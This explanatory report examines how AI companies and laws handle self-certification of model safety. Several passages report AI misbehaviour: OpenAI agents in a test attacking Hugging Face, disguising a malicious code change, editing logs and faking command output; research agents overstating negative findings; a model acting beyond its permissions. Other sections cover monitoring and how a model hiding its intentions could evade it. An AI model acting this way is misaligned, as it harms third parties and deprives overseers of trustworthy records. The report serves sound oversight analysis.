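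Self-preference bias is not universal. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, but its Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8% lower than the other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on images and text, though little in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone who uses an AI grader therefore has to measure that grader's bias instead of assuming a standard correction.

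In the study by Awuni and colleagues, answer order was a bigger problem than favouritism. The judges changed their verdict 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the two answers. Showing each pair in both orders deals with the order effect, and drawing the panel equally from several model families reduces favouritism. Other panels gave a different outcome from such a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

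These were older models judging ordinary chat answers, and current models may do better or worse on safety questions. Brackwater's uplift study is fairly safe from this bias, because whether a novice got into the network is a matter of fact. The bias matters more when a grader must decide whether an answer gives an attacker "substantial help".

### Good engineering, poor judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can plan and judge research in addition to carrying it out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who also helped set up the study, then graded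 the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The way the agents failed is worrying for safety testing. They tried sensible ideas on small datasets, saw no effect and presented this as a finding. One author called the step from a few failed signals to "there are no signals" a "huge leap". A safety claim is often a negative finding too, and an agent that makes the same leap might fail at six attacks on Brackwater's filter and report that the filter works.

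A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, did better than one might expect from the argument about copies. It never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the flaws that the human authors later raised. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. An outside AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

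They also tried a rule to make the agents explore more. An agent could not start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, so another AI agent could waive the wait. One agent settled on a method after five hours.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model. The agents showed poor judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results.

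### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its research in August as AL4, up from less than 1% in February.

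Anthropic based its estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI R&D work on internal records, including Slack messages, and used Claude to rate how much Claude had contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

A constant rate of wrong AL4 ratings can't explain the rise. If the rating model had wrongly given AL4 to 10% of the work in both months, the February figure would have been around 10% or more, not under 1%. This assumes that the same model rated both months in the same way. The error rate could also have grown if much more of the work was just below AL4 by August, because slight leniency would then give many more tasks an AL4 rating.

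Outsiders could settle most of this by rating a random sample of the records. With 400 records, they could estimate a share near 26% to within about 4 percentage points. METR's staff at Anthropic would be well placed to do it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records under terms that allowed it to redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

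The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Even at one million tokens per transcript, three people reading full-time would have needed more than ten years.

The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. METR lists several errors that it caught. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

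The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem.

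METR expects that other errors remain. It noticed no lies by its analysis agents but isn't confident it would have caught any. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI.

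Because METR disclosed all this, readers can decide which conclusions to trust. The number of messages the agents exchanged is probably reliable. METR's account of what the agents were thinking deserves more caution, because it depends more on a model's summaries, which tended to be charitable.

### Keeping the checks and records out of reach

The most direct remedy is a check that the system that produced the work did not write and can't edit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu et al., 2026) surveys systems that modify themselves and cites work in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. If such a system can also revise its own criteria, a higher score may only mean that the test got easier. Kirgis and colleagues' study is a small trial of an outside check, since the agents had no influence over the researchers'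 grades. Trials of automatic gates are less encouraging, and ResearchLoop's results were weak.

A separate log can stop an agent from changing earlier records, but it will still store output that was fake when it was logged. The agents in the Hugging Face incident edited the logs they could reach. Those edits did not affect METR's transcripts, which came from another logging system. However, METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found ways to fake the output of their own commands while the commands were running. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

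OpenAI kept those transcripts itself, which doesn't protect against a company altering its own records. An outside party could instead keep a register where people can add signed statements but nobody can remove them. Technical standards for such registers exist. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* that these registers can't determine whether the evidence is sufficient or whether an approval still covers the current wording.

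Their own remedy is a separate right to publish one exact claim. Suppose Brackwater's reviewer approves the sentence "uplift is at most 5 points with the filter on". An AI writing assistant then shortens it to "uplift is at most 5 points" for the company's website. The study and the signature are genuine, but neither supports the shortened claim that customers read.

Under the scheme, software issues a permit only if six conditions hold for the exact version that readers will see. The conditions require, among other things, that the evidence and test runs match the claim, that a person has approved this wording, and that the page shows what that person approved. As under deny by default, the software withholds the permit if any condition can't be verified. Brackwater could use the permit only once, so it would need a new permit for the shortened sentence.

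Tiltack and colleagues have tested the design only in-house. They explored 110,764 permitted states of the system in computer models and confirmed that 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups produced the expected errors. They have not tried the design with a real publisher, and no independent group has rebuilt it from the specification.

A permit also preserves any mistake in the approval. Tiltack and colleagues cite another study in which a working checker accepted 291 of 302 answers that the study labelled unsupported. A simpler method accepted only 41, but it also rejected more of the supported answers. Tying a permit to the exact wording would not have prevented the checker from accepting those 291 answers.

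When a person signs off on the results, someone can be held to account for such mistakes. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, explains why delegating to software differs from delegating to a colleague. An employer can question or discipline an employee who approves a bad result, but when an AI agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the company has named someone. Colleagues also say when they don't know, while AI systems sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. The evidence from financial auditing that signatures help does not cover people who sign for an AI agent's work.

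### What sampling can and cannot catch

The usual reply is that people can't keep up. Dykstra accepts that agents produce work faster than meetings, sign-offs and audits can handle. At Anthropic, human review of code had become the bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

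People can measure how often a common fault occurs without reading every record. Reading 400 records would be enough to check Anthropic's index, whether the company had 10,000 or 10 million, provided that someone other than the rating model chose the 400 at random.

METR found a gap in its own evidence by sampling. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three of those fifteen among the 285 or so transcripts it had at the time. OpenAI's own check put the share at about 30%, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. METR repeated the exercise and concluded that the new set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The method worked because each message was short and the question had a definite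 answer.

Rare events are much harder to sample. Suppose that 5 of a week's 100,000 flagged transcripts show an agent hiding something serious. Someone who reads 300 at random has about a 1.5% chance of seeing any of the 5. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 45,000.

The 50 cases that people at Anthropic see are the ones its automated review ranks highest. This is a sensible way to find trouble, but it doesn't reveal cases the automated review ranked too low. Anthropic could add 50 randomly chosen transcripts each week. If a year's worth contained nothing serious, the rate of serious cases would probably be below 3/2,600, or about 0.12%, which could still mean more than 100 serious cases a week. The estimate would also mix results from several generations of models.

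A certifier has an easier job than a monitor because she checks the evidence for a few claims rather than everything the agents do. Even so, sampling may not be enough. If she regrades 30 of Brackwater's 300 smuggling attempts at random and agrees with the AI grader every time, as many as 27 of the 300 could still have the wrong grade. That is too many for a claim that depends on the monitoring system having caught every attempt. She should regrade all 300, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each.

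## Who decides inside AI companies

Brackwater's chief executive can sign a waiver because Brackwater's own rules allow it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules of this kind, which list the dangers the company tests for, the safeguards it plans to add and, in varying detail, who approves a release. All three companies keep the final decision for themselves.

### Three policies compared

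The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, in Anthropic's column, is a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors.

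| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Staff, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Staff, with advice from outside experts | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Writes the risk assessment | In-house experts | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who add a safety case at critical levels |
| Advises | Internal reviewers and usually some trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Nobody named |
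| Decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Can overrule | Board and Trust, whose approval is compulsory only in one case | Board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release | Nobody named |
| Changes the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI | Google, with review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
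| If evidence is missing or inconclusive | No general rule; the research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is | Staff judge all the evidence together; no release at the "High" level until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | No general rule; no release at a listed level until the governance function accepts the remaining risk |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether to certify a risk assessment as adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. Neither runs the tests, so the arrangement would probably satisfy the product certification rule that keeps testers out of certification decisions. But the officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, which is hard to reconcile with Clark and Wilson's principle that nobody should both approve a procedure and use it.

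Anthropic's board and Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve it beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's model adds to the risk from other companies' models. Google DeepMind also lets its staff consider what competitors have released.

Suppose a competitor's unfiltered model already raises novices' success at hacking by 18 percentage points, and Brackwater's model would do the same. Most novices could use the competitor's model, so Brackwater can argue that its own adds almost no risk. Next year the competitor can make the same argument by pointing to Brackwater's model. Both arguments may be correct, but neither company ever has to fix its model. Requiring the board's approval for such arguments is sensible for this reason, and Anthropic also promises to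 say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

OpenAI has said that its board and the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. But the committee relies on briefings from the company's leadership. If it has no other source of information, its authority may be mostly formal, like that of the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

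The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long and names no committee or officer. Readers can't tell whether the people who accept the remaining risk are safety researchers or the managers who want to launch the product. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the section thin and the outside accountability limited, but considers the new version an improvement overall.

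### What happens when nobody can tell

Google DeepMind comes close to denying release by default in one respect. Once a model has reached one of the capability levels listed in the company's framework, the company can't release it until somebody has accepted the remaining risk. But the framework automatically treats the risk as acceptable if the model hasn't reached any of these levels, and a weak test could fail to show that a dangerous model has reached one.

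To guard against this, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. When a model triggers an alert, staff examine it more closely, and they may raise the alert threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level. Suppose Brackwater's alert goes off when a model completes 15% of the hacking tasks, and staff decide that 15% is harmless and raise the threshold to 25%. They may be right, because a first guess at an alert threshold is often too low. But they raised it after seeing the result, so an outsider would need their reasons to know whether the change was justified.

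Anthropic used to have a stricter rule for unclear evidence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from each dangerous threshold, so an unresolved result was enough to require them. Under the current version, the threshold for automated AI research counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so an unresolved result doesn't trigger anything by itself. Anthropic still has to discuss the uncertainty in its risk reports.

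OpenAI treated unclear evidence cautiously in August 2026. Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Under the framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. The caution also required more computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

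### Claude Opus 4 and the dropped promise

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards against model theft and misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it applied them because it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. No outside body could have forced it to do so. Someone cynical about self-certification would not have expected the company to interpret its own unclear evidence against its commercial interest.

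The dispute was about the tests for ASL-4, the next safety level. Anthropic had promised to define each level's tests by the time it developed models at the level below, so critics expected the ASL-4 tests to be ready when it released a model under ASL-3. But version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect 52 days before the release, had dropped the promise.

Anthropic said that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the promise would add needless complexity. For example, a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate AI research. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It could also have argued that the old promise didn't yet apply, because it had not concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

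Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but the new promise lacks a benefit of the old one, which made the company design the next test before it had a model that might fail it. Anthropic also did little to draw attention to the change. On its web page about the policy's history, the company describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced, which appears in the changelog at the back of the policy.

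Anthropic changed the policy again eight days before releasing Opus 4. ASL-3 had been meant to stop all thieves except the most sophisticated insiders working for foreign states. Version 2.2 widened that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the model's filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this. That may be true, but a customer who read that Opus 4 had ASL-3 protection would have had to check which version of the policy applied.

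### Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

These changes were small compared with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

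Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

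- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

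Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little. If it can't tell how close OpenAI is to a highly capable model or how well Google protects one, neither promise applies and Anthropic may continue. This is the opposite of deny by default, under which missing evidence stops a release. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

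The best argument for the change is that the old promise may not have been credible. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure should say so beforehand. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish more, including a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. This information is useful to governments, but it is odd for a company to certify this about itself.

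Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after judging that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the existing threshold for automated research. It had also said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. The timing invites suspicion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape that duty, and the company published a report on those risks for Opus 4.6 anyway. Still, the episode shows why a company should not write a standard that binds only itself.

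Anthropic seems to agree in principle. It writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

### How fast is twice as fast?

The threshold for automated research has since been the hardest one for Anthropic to judge. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and better methods together used to produce a 9-fold gain each year. At double the rate, one year would produce the gain of two:

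9 × 9 = 9² = 81

At 1.5 times the rate, the yearly gain would rise from a factor of 9 to a factor of 27 (9^1.5). Small differences in the estimated rate therefore mean large differences in what a company's models can do a year later.

Anthropic clarified the threshold's definition in April 2026 and revised it on 8 July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace may stay steady. METR thought the models Anthropic had a week after the July revision had plausibly crossed the threshold.

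The next public estimate came in September, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz notes that it put the speedup at 1.5 or more. That estimate alone doesn't show whether the condition was met, because a speedup of 1.5 or more could be 2.

By early November, outsiders and Anthropic were interpreting the same rule differently. Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold.

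*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that the statements in the system card and the prospectus can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The policy allows this, because Anthropic can cross the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubled rate.

The distinction could affect what Anthropic must do next. Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports is compulsory only for "highly capable" models, and a model qualifies only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without yet having a model that requires the review. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead might apply sooner, since it also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop".

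Anthropic eventually ruled against itself, five days after METR published its study and shortly before selling shares, when it had other reasons to be careful about its public statements. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion as quickly without METR.

### Companies that refuse themselves

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that in internal tests the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

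Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its own next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, and that the company would use the time to improve its protection against theft and its standards for the model's behaviour. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

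These decisions are good evidence against the view that a company will always pass its own product. They are weaker evidence that it will refuse whenever it should, because a company mainly counts the losses it would bear itself. Suppose releasing a model would earn Brackwater $1 billion, and a disaster would cost Brackwater $30 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Let q be the chance of a disaster. Brackwater gains on average from refusing only if:

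q × $30 billion > $1 billion, so q > 3.3%

Brackwater decides against releasing the model without a regulator's intervention if the chance of disaster is 5%, but releases it if the chance is 2%. If the disaster would cost society as a whole $200 billion, however, a 2% chance means an expected loss of $4 billion, four times what Brackwater earns.

GPT-6.1 Astra may have been an easy case by this measure. A model that exceeds its permissions is both dangerous and a poor product, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could also sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Anthropic's delay didn't obviously hurt it with investors either, since HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that its shares were up 8%. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that mostly endangered other people.

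Refusals also reveal less about a company's rules than they seem to. Outsiders who know only that GPT-6.1 Astra failed can't predict whether a slightly better model would pass, because they don't know how often Astra left its authorised scope or how often OpenAI would have tolerated. If OpenAI published both figures, outsiders could check whether it held the next model to the same limit.

### Internal audit

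Internal auditors are employees who check other departments' work and report to the board instead of to those departments' managers. They can read records that a company would never show an outsider and work throughout the year rather than for a few weeks before a launch. They could find out, for example, whether Brackwater's chief executive saw all ten uplift studies or only the one that passed.

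Anthropic has some parts of such a system. It promises regular internal reviews of how it follows its policy, and about once a year it hires an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. Staff must also be able to take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. Google DeepMind assesses its own compliance at least once a year.

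Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy shows that internal checks can find problems. The company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

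These admissions were candid. The missing techniques were a real weakness because they could make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in technique, but it relaxed the rule for two of the other problems. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse, and it dropped the fixed margin, saying that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. Both reasons may be sound, but the people who had broken the rules also chose the remedy. An internal auditor can't prevent that unless the board is willing to insist on a different remedy.

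Safety goals need the same kind of checking. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find at least as many ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declares the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic also built the system and compared its findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. An internal auditor could check whether the comparison counted ten versions of one trick as ten findings, and whether it left out any bounty in which the outsiders did better.

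An internal auditor may own shares in the company, and her promotion may depend on a manager she has criticised. The board can reduce her dependence on that manager by setting her pay and deciding whether she keeps her job, but it can't make her independent of the company's success. Her findings are therefore better suited to correcting the company's mistakes than to reassuring the public.

### Safety cases before training continues

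In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to customers.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It also moves the gate earlier, which matters because a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a gate only at release would have come too late to stop them.

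Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) suggests what such an argument may look like. Its section on models that might secretly work against people rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. A reviewer can challenge one claim at a time, which is easier than disputing a general verdict of "low risk". The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which may catch errors but isn't an independent check.

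Arguments of this kind can make a set of safeguards look stronger than it is. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection, including monitoring, closed-off computers and training the model to behave well. These layers add little to each other if one weakness can defeat several of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring works best when a model states its intentions while reasoning. A model that has learned to hide its intentions might get past the monitors and also pass the tests of its behaviour. Reviewers of the safety case should therefore ask for evidence that the layers fail independently, and should test them together.

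The proposal's value also depends on who can reject a safety case. If the team training a model writes the case and its own managers accept it, the result is better-organised self-certification. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee could provide a more independent judgement, but OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. If OpenAI made that review compulsory and stopped the training run until the group had answered, the training team could not proceed on its own approval.

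## Who decides under the law

OpenAI can make its safety reviews compulsory this year and optional next year. A law is harder to change, but most laws written for advanced AI so far leave the release decision to the developer.

The European Union regulates both AI systems sold for particular uses and the general-purpose models behind them. Illinois, California and New York have passed laws about the developers of the largest models, while the US government relies on voluntary arrangements. In the table, a notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products.

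| Regime | Who tests | Who certifies | Who can stop a release | If nobody has approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk systems | Provider | Provider | National authorities, usually after release | No sale until the provider completes its own assessment |
| EU, some biometric systems | Provider, and the notified body if the provider's tests don't satisfy it | Notified body | Notified body, by refusing a certificate; national authorities later | No sale |
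| EU, general-purpose models | Developer, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Nobody | European Commission | Release can go ahead |
| Illinois | Developer | Nobody; an auditor reports on the developer's compliance | Nobody named in the Act | Release can go ahead |
| California | Developer | Nobody, unless the developer hires a verification organisation | Nobody named in the new auditing laws | Release can go ahead |
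| New York | Developer | Nobody | Nobody named in the Act | Release can go ahead |
| US federal review | Developer; agencies ask for a month's early access | No published rule | No published rule | Participation is voluntary |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can't sell it until someone has completed a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, including those for data, accuracy and human oversight.

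For most uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own AI system under Annex VI. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares the AI system's technical documents with the requirements, and checks that it designed the AI system as the documents describe. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark to show buyers that the product meets EU rules.

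Suppose a recruitment firm builds an applicant-ranking tool on top of Brackwater's model. The firm can't lawfully sell the tool without evidence of its accuracy. This is deny by default, except that the firm decides whether its own evidence is good enough. The firm can also conclude that the tool isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards can choose to assess itself instead, but any other provider of these systems must go to a notified body. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If it refuses a certificate, the provider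 can't sell the system.

The provider normally chooses the notified body, which gives it some room to look for one that suits it. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place. AI systems inside products such as medical devices go through the product's existing assessment.

The Act also lets a national authority grant a temporary waiver, which allows a provider to sell a high-risk system before its assessment is complete. The waiver requires exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting lives, and the assessment has to continue in the meantime. An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still turns out to be dangerous.

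None of this binds high-risk systems yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Brackwater's own model falls under different rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. It doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

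Developers can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They are also exempt if they looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

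Under deny by default, a company without an outside evaluation would have to wait. The code's second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, and a shortage of them isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. But the exception gives Brackwater a reason not to search hard for an evaluator. It might offer a low fee or terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine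 it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is the strongest legal power any authority in the table has over a general-purpose model, but the Commission has to find a reason to use it. If Brackwater launches a dangerous model, customers can keep using it while the Commission gathers evidence, so an unresolved question has much the same legal effect as a pass during that time.

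### A duty to be audited without a need for permission

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. The Act restricts the auditor's financial ties to the company.

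The auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied" with the Act's rules, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether any model is safe.

An auditor might not look at Brackwater's claim about novices and hacking. The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of serious harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. These incidents include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human supervision. A novice who follows the model's advice step by step is arguably supervising the attack, so it may fall outside the definition. New York uses the same definition.

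Suppose Brackwater's framework sets a similar 5-point limit for help with biological weapons. Its staff measure 18 points, and Brackwater releases the model anyway. The release violates the Act because it breaks the company's own framework. The auditor should report it, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for each later violation. If the release is worth $1 billion to Brackwater, the first penalty is at most 0.1% of that.

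Brackwater could avoid even this penalty by changing the framework first. The Act gives a company 30 days after a material change to publish the change and its justification. On a literal reading, Brackwater could raise its limit to 20 points on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. It couldn't make materially misleading statements about the danger, and the justification might embarrass it, but no official has to accept that justification before the release.

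The audit also comes late, so a company that releases a new model every few weeks may have replaced the audited models by the time the auditor reports. According to the law firm Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

The Illinois auditor should at least see more than the public does. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. The company must then publish the audit report with redactions and explain them as far as it safely can. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy on request. An Attorney General could presumably obtain the redacted material in a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue before seeing it.

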